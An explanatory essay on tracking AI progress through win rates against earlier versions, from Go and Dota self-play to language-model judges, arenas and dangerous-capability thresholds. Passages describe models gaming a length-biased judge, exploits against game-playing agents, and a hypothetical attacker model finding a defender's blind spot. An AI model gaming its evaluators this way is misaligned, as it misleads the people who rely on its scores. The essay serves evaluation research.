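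"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports the program's progress as TrueSkill ratings, measured against 83 reference agents, most of them saved from the program's own training. Random play was rated 0, a simple scripted program that could beat beginners about 105, and the final version 254. A lead of 8.3 points meant winning about 80% of the time. Each new version played 750 games, only against reference agents close to its level, and the reference agents' ratings stayed fixed.

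The Dota evaluation was much like SAI's panel, but the game kept changing. Dota's publisher released updates and OpenAI gave the program new actions, so old agents had to play under rules they had never trained on. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated the ratings of newer agents. OpenAI (2019) reported that the April 2019 version beat the August 2018 version 99.9% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 1,200 Elo points. It noted that the match used the newer version of the game, which favoured the newer program.

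Games against professional teams give a check that doesn't depend on old agents:

| Date | Opponents | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret, paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 1 | 4 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The program's improvement over its past versions clearly carried over to games against people, but how much carried over is less certain because the teams differed in strength and the rules varied from match to match. A program with a true win rate of 78% would win 12 games in a row about one time in 20.

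After OpenAI Five's match with OG, Berner and colleagues trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of the games between them. This is better evidence of progress than a win over a past version, because Rerun came from a separate training run. But the two programs shared the same design, rewards and training method. Rerun also has no recorded matches against professionals, so nobody knows how much of its advantage over OpenAI Five would have carried over to a team like OG.

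OpenAI also tested whether clever strategies could exploit OpenAI Five by letting the public play it for four days in April 2019. OpenAI knew that such strategies could exploit its earlier program for one-on-one Dota, even though that program had gone from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month, according to *More on Dota 2* (2017). Irpan (2019), who wrote about the OG match, fully expected someone to find a simple trick that worked against OpenAI Five.

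The program won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of these, and the program won 99.0% of the rest. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games in total. One team won ten games, and three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The program wasn't learning during the event, so a method that worked once could work again. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that two teams seemed to have worked out how to beat it.

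Ten wins by one team can't be luck if the program loses about one game in 170, but they could reflect either exceptional skill or a trick. The players who beat it were mostly very highly ranked, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. KataGo, by contrast, lost to an adversary that a novice could beat. But four days of human attempts search for exploits much less thoroughly than training an adversary does.

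### Where the gains carried over

Leela Zero on the full board, Stockfish, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five all had a lot of room to improve, and their gains were large compared with differences in style between versions. The 7×7 networks had almost no room to improve, but their promotions continued. A win over the last version is therefore most reliable as a sign of progress while a program is improving quickly. Near a plateau, a win is more likely to reflect a cycle among versions or a counter to the last one. That is also when a developer most needs to know whether training is still worth paying for.

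The developers of the successful programs also tested them against old releases, fixed panels, rival programs or professional players, and sometimes against several of these. Tests against outside opponents were usually few and far apart, so they are much stronger evidence for the overall trend than for any single step. For example, OpenAI Five played no professional team between February and April 2019, and only its internal ratings cover the versions from that period.

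These records probably make self-play look more reliable than it is, because a program that cycles through the same strategies without improving rarely becomes famous. The 7×7 runs are on record only because Morandin and colleagues were trying to build a Go program that could aim for bigger wins.

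## Language models compared with their earlier versions

In Go, chess and Dota, the rules decide who wins. Some researchers have language models play games against copies of themselves, where the rules also decide the winner. More often, a developer gives two versions of a model the same prompts and counts how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the new version's answers. Public arenas collect such preferences from their visitors and turn them into Elo-style ratings. In a judged comparison or an arena, a win means that a person or a model preferred an answer, which can still be wrong.

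### Games against copies

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to play a simple form of hide-and-seek. In each of a match's 50 rounds, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. At the game's Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. A player who does this averages zero against every opponent.

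In one training run, the model played 20 matches in each role against a frozen copy of its starting version, then trained on those games. Its results went up and down over six checkpoints. The final model's average scores per match were:

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +26.9 | +27.2 |
| Program that models how its opponent learns | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
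| Itself | +5.5 | −5.5 |

The win-stay, lose-shift program repeats its action after winning a round and switches after losing one, so anyone who spots the rule can predict every move. Beating it is a modest achievement, since an untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 48 points out of 50 against it in one test. The loss to GPT-5.4 is more informative. With 20 matches per role, chance would rarely move an average by more than about three points, so GPT-5.4 was exploiting some pattern in the model's choices, and the model would have scored higher by choosing its moves with a coin flip.

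The last row can't show progress, because the two scores must sum to zero. In a separate run, Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen opponent with the newest version before each of three rounds of training. The seeker's average score against its own hider rose from 6.8 to 17. The seeker may have improved, or the hider may have become more predictable. Against the program that models its opponent's learning, the final seeker averaged −0.5 and the final hider +2.0, and neither score was clearly different from zero.

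The gap between self-play and outside results can be much larger when the two sides have different roles. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 social games. In one of these, Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others, the villagers, discuss who the werewolves are and vote to remove them. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against other models but only 37% against itself.

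GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models' villagers and 37% against its own. Its villagers cast 77% of their daytime votes for a werewolf, while the four smallest models in the tournament did no better than chance. The self-play win rate also depends on how far the rules favour one side. Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model, won 90% of its self-play games as the werewolves, probably because its villagers were poor at finding them. If a new version of GPT-5-mini improved equally in both roles, its self-play win rate might not change.

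The choice of outside opponents mattered less. When He and colleagues recalculated each model's overall rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents, the rating changed by only 8 Elo points on average. That average covers 18 games, so the effect could still be larger in a single game or role.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5-mini could learn from self-play without changing its weights. The model played ten games against itself, read the transcripts and wrote a strategy playbook, which the researchers added to its prompt. Werewolves with the playbook won 67% of their games against plain GPT-5-mini, up from 37% without it. The model then wrote three more playbooks, each based on games played with the previous one. With these, the werewolves won 47%, 55% and 50% of their games.

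Each figure comes from 60 games and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the first gain is probably real, but the later three can't be ranked reliably. Averaged over both sides of three games, the first playbook added 51 Elo points and the later ones added between 0 and 19. The opponent was always the same model, GPT-5-mini, without a playbook, so even the first gain may partly come from countering the way that model plays.

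### Better play and better reasoning

Most people who train a language model on games want it to improve at something else. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured improvement both at games and at other tasks. They used a language model to write 26 new two-player games. They then compared training on three existing games (tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a trading game) with training on those three plus the new ones.

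Each pipeline had two stages. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, then trained by playing against itself. Li and colleagues tested its general ability on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. They measured its play by the share of best-of-three series it won against a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in 54 game variants that neither pipeline had used in training.

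| Training games | Benchmarks before self-play | Benchmarks after | Series won before self-play | Series won after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing games | 60.6 | 62.5 | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| All the games | 62.5 | 64.9 | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The untrained model averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks, so most of the gain came from imitation and only about two points from self-play. Self-play on the three existing games improved play more than self-play on the larger set did, but raised the benchmark average slightly less. The pipelines used different training formulas, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the games. With 702 series per result, the 2.8-point improvement in play on the larger set could be due to chance.

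Part of the difference in playing strength comes from how well the models follow the rules. After self-play, the model trained on three games lost a quarter of its games on grid boards by moving to an occupied square or by exceeding its token limit. A similar problem inflated the rating gap between the two tic-tac-toe models that Nagar and Tan compared.

Self-play also temporarily lowered benchmark scores. When Li and colleagues trained on the larger set with the older formula, the benchmark average was below its starting point for most of the run, and scores on knowledge questions dropped by more than five points before they recovered. Training rewarded the model only for its game results, and a developer who tracked only those results would have missed the decline.

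In some self-play, the two roles don't compete for a win. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes training tasks as computer programs and also learns to solve them. It is rewarded for writing tasks that become much easier with a hint, which favours tasks that are solvable but still too hard without help. The tasks change as the solver improves, so its success rate on them could stay level even as its ability grows. Liu and colleagues therefore use outside benchmarks. On eight of these, their 30-billion-parameter model averaged 5.3 points higher than the best alternative trained on a fixed set of tasks.

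### Training on a judge's preferences

Few of the tasks people give language models have a winner under fixed rules, so developers often rely on a judge. In iterated preference training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge picks better and worse ones. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

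In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's results over three rounds on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, while the average answer became more than twice as long. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the rising win rate could reflect better answers, longer ones or both.

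AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled score, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. The table shows this score alongside results from MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations out of ten, and Arena-Hard, which gives win rates on difficult prompts. SPPO and IPO are formulas for training on preferences. For both, the model wrote five answers per prompt and a small judge called PairRM compared them.

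| Model and method | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| | MT-Bench | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| | Arena-Hard (%) | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| | MT-Bench | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| | Arena-Hard (%) | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | 20.8 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
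| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |

The IPO rows are the clearest case of length bias. Between the first and third rounds, answers became more than 60% longer, and the raw win rate rose by nearly two points while the length-controlled win rate fell by almost four. A developer who saw only the raw win rates would have concluded that the third version was better than the first.

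In the SPPO results, all three measures improved in every round with Mistral, but with Llama one kept rising while the other two fell slightly. The Arena-Hard decline, which Chen and colleagues call a severe collapse, was only 1.2 percentage points, and both declines may be noise. The results do support the weaker claim that a seven-point gain on one judged test can come with no gain on two others.

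Chen and colleagues blame overconfident judging. PairRM often declared a near-certain winner between two answers that meant almost the same thing, and SPPO then trained the model to reproduce that verdict. Their remedy moves the judge's probability towards 50% when the answers are similar:

adjusted probability = ½ + (1 − similarity) × (judge's probability − ½)

If the similarity is 0.9 and the judge gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, the adjusted chance is 54.5%. A second change keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. With both changes, Llama's scores no longer fell over the three rounds, and it finished with 8.22 on MT-Bench and 31.5% on Arena-Hard.

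The same model, which has eight billion parameters, reached a length-controlled score of 41.0% on AlpacaEval, just above the 40.5% of Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model from Anthropic. It probably scored this well because three rounds of training on one judge's preferences had taught it a style that other judges also rate highly, not because it was as capable overall.

### Learning to tell old answers from human ones

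A related method, SPIN, uses no judge. In each round, it trains the model to make human-written answers more likely relative to answers from the model's previous version, which serves as the opponent. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN on Mistral-7B for five rounds and compared it with their own method, using the average score on ten benchmarks. Before training with either method, the model scored 48.4.

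| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

SPIN's peak score was less than a point above that of the model before training, and much of the change in score came from one mathematics benchmark, so which round it peaked in means little. But five rounds of training against past versions clearly did little for the model's general ability. SPACE kept improving, though it made three quarters of its gain in the first two rounds.

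Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. SPIN rewards widening the gap between human and generated answers, so training has no useful direction once the model's answers closely resemble human ones.

The gap can also widen when the model becomes less likely to produce the human answers, as long as its old answers become even less likely. This happened during SPIN's first round. For example, if the logarithm of the probability falls by 1 for a human answer and by 3 for an old one, the gap grows by 2, and SPIN's objective rewards this. SPACE rewards the two changes separately, and the human answers became more likely under it.

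The previous version still produced useful training material. When Wang and colleagues kept training on the first round's generated answers, performance levelled off. Training on new answers from the updated model improved it further.

### How a judge can create cycles

A judge's preferences can create a cycle among versions of a language model, as the rules do in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate answer when it can detect a difference in accuracy, and the longer answer when it can't. Each new version of the model writes slightly longer answers than the last, with slightly more mistakes. The judge can't detect such a small difference in accuracy, so each version beats the one before it. After ten rounds, the difference is large enough to detect, and the judge prefers the first version to the last. A developer who had compared only neighbouring versions would have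 recorded ten improvements in a row.

A single judge can also be consistent on every prompt and still produce a cycle across prompts. Suppose a third of the prompts concern mathematics, a third writing and a third advice. On mathematics, the judge ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst. On writing it ranks them B, C, A, and on advice C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

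Tests such as AlpacaEval save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline instead of with each other. If the preferences are cyclic, the choice of baseline decides the ranking. With the three models above, the win rates would be:

| Baseline | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B |

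Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that this sensitivity to the baseline affects real rankings, and that a round robin gives more reliable ones. In the example, a round robin would give all three models an average of 50%, correctly showing that none is better overall. The cycle would remain, however, so anyone choosing between A and B for writing would have to look at the results on writing prompts separately.

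Better instructions don't seem to solve the problem. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 is significantly intransitive as a judge, and the six prompt templates Xu and colleagues tried brought only limited improvement.

A model's score can depend heavily on the judge. The third-round SPPO version of Llama had a length-controlled score of 38.8% with GPT-4 as the judge and 44.8% with GPT-4 Turbo, a six-point difference that is almost as large as the gain between the first and third rounds. Developers comparing versions therefore have to keep the judge and the baseline fixed, and should repeat the comparison with a second judge to see whether the order holds.

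### Preference arenas

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, can compare two versions of a model without matching them directly, because its ratings connect them through shared opponents. Most of those opponents come from other developers, which avoids one weakness of self-play. Cycles also seem to matter little there, since Tang and colleagues found that Elo predicted the votes about as well as more complicated systems did.

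But a rating that predicts votes well is still a measure of votes. He and colleagues collected published scores for the models in their tournament, and three of them show how far preferences can depart from other measures:

| Model | LMArena rating | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA (%) | Overall rating in the social games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1365 | 66.9 | 42.8 | 1019 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1342 | 59.5 | 34.9 | 997 |
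| GPT-4o | 1336 | 74.8 | 52.1 | 1066 |

GPT-4o led on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, and in the social games, but it was last of the three on LMArena. The LMArena gaps are small, since a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of votes and a 6-point lead is close to a tie. Even so, the LMArena ratings don't reflect Gemma 3 12B's 15-point deficit to GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Visitors may have asked mostly for things that both models do well, in which case tone and layout could decide the vote.

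Developers can also inflate a new model's Arena rating by entering several variants and publishing only the best result. If ten equally good variants each received 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength, the best result would be about 10 points above the variant's true rating on average, through luck alone. With 300 votes each, the overestimate would be about 30 points, as large as Gemma 3 27B's lead over GPT-4o.

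Collecting new votes on the chosen variant would remove the luck from its rating, as replaying a match does for a checkpoint that has passed a promotion test. It wouldn't remove the effect of a real difference in style. If the ten variants are equally capable but visitors prefer the style of one, that one will win again. Its rating will correctly predict further votes without showing any gain in capability over the previous version.

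## Using win rates to track capability and danger thresholds

Several AI companies have said that they will apply stronger safeguards once their models reach certain thresholds of dangerous capability. These thresholds mostly describe what a model would enable someone to do. Win rates, whether from games or from a judge's votes, measure how a new model compares with other models, so a model can beat its predecessor every time without getting any closer to a threshold.

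### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic considers its automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also has an alternative test for this threshold, based on the pace of progress.

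OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, under which a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The baseline is someone with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The High threshold for AI self-improvement similarly compares researchers with their own 2024 baseline.

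These baselines don't change when the company trains a new model. A developer could test the biological threshold directly by giving the same harmless stand-in tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which can use the model. Matches between models can't replace that experiment because they don't involve novices.

Models that differ in strength can receive the same risk classification. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models: a flagship called Sol, a cheaper model called Terra and a fast, low-cost one called Luna. Sol would presumably win most direct comparisons with Luna, but OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in self-improvement. For a newer model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on test results and expert assessment.

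### Where earlier models come in

Earlier models matter more when a company decides whether to test again. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Between reports, it has to publish an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar rule covers models it uses only internally, with a deadline of 30 days after it determines that the risks are significantly higher. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a model needs less testing if it is similar to one already judged safe.

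Anthropic's policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, and a win rate could help supply one. For example, a developer might decide to repeat its dangerous-capability tests whenever a new version scores 64% against the last version tested, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, a long series of small gains never triggers a new test, however large the total. Anthropic's wording partly avoids this because the reference is a model with a published analysis, not simply the latest model. However, an analysis in a system card (the document that accompanies a release) counts, so a series of brief analyses could still move the reference forward in small steps.

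In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Win rates can't measure that distance because they only compare models with one another.

### Six checkpoints in a row

Suppose a developer saves six checkpoints and each beats the one before it 60% of the time. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, or a lead of about 70 Elo points. Over five steps the odds multiply to 7.6 to 1, so the Elo model predicts that the sixth checkpoint will beat the first 88% of the time.

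That prediction has a margin of error too. If each of the five matches has 200 games, luck could put the predicted score anywhere from about 80% to 93%, so a measured score of 84% would be no reason to suspect a cycle.

If the sixth checkpoint scores 88% against the first, the gains have added up as Elo predicts, at least between these two versions. That score is good evidence that the sixth is stronger in the game they are playing. But Elo predicts win rates only from differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to all six ratings would leave every prediction unchanged. The win rates therefore can't show whether all six checkpoints are useless to a would-be attacker, all six are already over the danger threshold, or the run crossed it somewhere in the middle.

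If the sixth checkpoint scores 50% against the first, the run may have gone in a circle, so that the two play much alike. Or the later checkpoints may have improved against most opponents while forgetting how to handle one thing that the first one does. The other matches among the six checkpoints, and matches against outside opponents, would help to tell these explanations apart. If the sixth checkpoint does much better than the first against outside opponents, the 50% score reflects a particular weakness rather than a lack of progress.

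At a 30% win rate, the first checkpoint leads by about 147 points, which is 500 points from the chain's prediction. A model that loses to an old version of itself can still have become much more capable at the task that the threshold describes. KataGo's losses to a weak adversary show that a strong model can lose to a weaker one. The 30% result is therefore not enough to conclude that training has damaged the model or that no danger test is needed.

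Ratings become more useful once the developer has tested some of the checkpoints directly. If human volunteers in a trial get no measurable help from the first checkpoint and a lot from the sixth, the developer can use the ratings of the four in between to choose which to test next. That choice is still a guess about where the threshold lies, because a checkpoint's usefulness to a novice doesn't have to rise in step with its playing strength.

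### False alarms and missed rises

A win rate can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate a model's capability. Suppose a laboratory trains one model to break into simulated computer networks and another to defend them. At the start, the attacker succeeds half the time, both against its training partner and against defenders from separate training runs. The table shows two invented outcomes after several rounds of training.

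| Newest attacker's success against | It has found one defender's blind spot | Attacker and defender have both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Newest defender | 90% | 50% |
| First defender | 50% | 88% |
| Defenders from separate runs | 50% | 80% |

In the middle column, the attacker has learned that the newest defender never checks one kind of log file. A developer who looks only at the first row will think offensive ability has risen sharply, and may delay a release or pay for safeguards the model doesn't need yet.

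The first row gives no warning in the last column because the attacker has become much better but its partner has kept pace (the Red Queen effect). This mistake is more dangerous because networks outside the laboratory don't have the newest defender.

A narrow exploit can still be a sign of real danger. Ring captures worked against several Go programs from separate developers, and a blind spot in a simulated defender might also exist in widely used security software. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity includes models that automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, so a model that could do this would count even if it were poor at every other kind of attack. Before dismissing a sudden jump in win rate, the developer needs to find out whether real systems share the weakness.

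### Thresholds on the pace of progress

Anthropic's alternative test for automated research compares the rate of progress with a baseline. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The baseline is both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

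Doubling here means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the year's factor would be 81.

Chained win rates would be a poor way to measure this, because the measured gain can double when the developer promotes new versions more often, even if real progress hasn't sped up. Suppose that a system really gains 200 Elo points a year, and that luck in choosing which versions to promote adds 20 false points per promotion. The chained rating would rise by 300 points in a first year with five promotions and by 600 in a second year with 20.

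The main public measurements rely on benchmarks instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. It fits a capability score to each model and a difficulty score to each benchmark, much as Elo fits ratings to players. Because models are scored on benchmarks and not on games against each other, a model can't raise its score by learning to counter its predecessor. It can still raise its score by specialising in the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

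Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used it in a study of how fast the company was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data as well, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

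| Measure | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 |
| AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

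The threshold of 2 falls well inside the interval around 1.9, so the benchmark estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who can test only public models would have seen a slower pace.

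Even Anthropic's own statements differed on whether it had crossed the threshold. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that an unpublished version of the report described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

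Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

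The most serious objection concerns the baseline. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the best ECI scores across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The recent speed-up could therefore be the same change happening later, with coding agents contributing less than METR believes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, although METR suggests two others. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

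This objection bears more on why progress sped up than on how much. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models did start improving about twice as fast, but it would be doubtful that automated research was responsible, which the threshold also requires. METR had access to internal evidence on this point, but nobody outside can check it because of the redactions.

A claim of doubled progress also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,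 though both multiply the horizon by ten. Elo has the same problem, since a 200-point gain may require different amounts of improvement from a beginner and a near-perfect player.

These figures mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show.

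### Indexes and tests of real work

An overall index can also hide differences that matter for a particular threshold. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company worried about automated research would probably care more about the software score.

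Small gaps in the index mean little. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, while Lee put it at 164 and Astra at 166. The two scores for Fable 5.1 may differ because the index was refitted as new results arrived.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it expects of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that they wanted such a test because benchmark designers often base difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than what people can do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and some developers train their models for the benchmarks.

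In that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the next round, which tested their successors. The two new models were roughly level at the top of the ECI, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Neither met the standard for an employee. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, updating Fable raised its average by 17 points, while updating Astra left its average unchanged.

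With so few tasks, one unusual result can move the average a lot. If there were still 11 tasks, a 50-point change on one of them would shift the average by 4.5 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of professional work, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GDPx puts the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first, though Kan and colleagues call that model bad at software engineering. How well an external test works as an anchor therefore depends on which tasks it includes.

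Some tests of professional work use pairwise comparison. In GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a judge compares two models' work on the same task, and the judge's preferences are converted into Elo ratings. This is practical for reports or spreadsheets, which have no single correct version, and it avoids a fixed maximum score. But a judge can prefer one of two reports even when a client would reject both. The ratings also reflect the judge's biases, as in other comparisons of language models.

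The Remote Labor Index measures AI agents against an absolute standard. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects where the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

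Those two figures show what a head-to-head score would leave out. Suppose that a model wins a comparison if it completes a project and the other doesn't, and that all other results count as ties worth half a win. The newer model's score is then

½ + (new success rate − old success rate)/2

Success rates of 41.3% and 2.5% give a score of about 69%, exactly the same as rates of 88.8% and 50%. In the first case, the newer model still fails most projects, while in the second it completes nearly nine in ten. A client deciding whether to hire people, or a company deciding whether a model can replace its researchers, would want to know which case applied.

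The index is an anchor for paid remote work, not for danger in general. A model could do well on freelance projects and give little help to someone trying to make a weapon, or the reverse, so each threshold needs a test that resembles the harm it describes.

### A reporting protocol

A laboratory that tracks progress against past versions could report six things alongside its win rates. Each can reveal an error that the others may not.

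| What to report | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full win-rate matrix | Cycles and inflated chains | Many more matches |
| Frozen, varied pool of opponents | A standard that moves with the system | Old opponents become too easy |
| Equal computing budgets | Gains that come from more search or longer reasoning | Lower scores than the system can reach |
| Held-out opponents | Adaptation to the archive | Separate training runs |
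| Trained adversary | Weaknesses that no existing opponent exploits | A new attack on each version |
| External anchor | No link between the rating and real ability | Expert time and slow results |

Playing 200 games between every pair of 30 versions takes 87,000 games, and each new version adds about 6,000. Language models take less computation to compare, because each version has to answer each prompt only once. The judge can then compare the stored answers in as many pairs as the developer wants. A laboratory that can't run every pairing should at least include matches between versions several steps apart, and should say how many candidates it tried before choosing the one it reports.

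The pool should contain opponents of different styles and strengths, including some that still beat the newest version. When the developer adds harder opponents, it should keep the old ones for a while so that the two scales overlap. Nash averaging can reduce the influence of near-copies, but the developer should also publish the underlying win rates, since a narrow result can change the Nash averaging ratings a lot.

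Measuring progress and judging danger require different computing budgets. To show that training has improved a system, both versions should get the same amount of search or reasoning. To judge danger, the newest version should get as much as a determined attacker could afford, because a threshold concerns what the model can do, however inefficiently. Anthropic's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index came from a high-effort setting, which is suitable for judging danger. To measure progress, the developer would need the older model's score at a similar effort.

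Held-out opponents lose their value if developers test against them too often. A team that keeps whichever version does best against the held-out group selects for success against that group, even if the system never trains on it. A laboratory could use one group for routine checks and keep another for major decisions. Opponents from old, separate training runs are the easiest to get, and SAI's developers built their panel from them.

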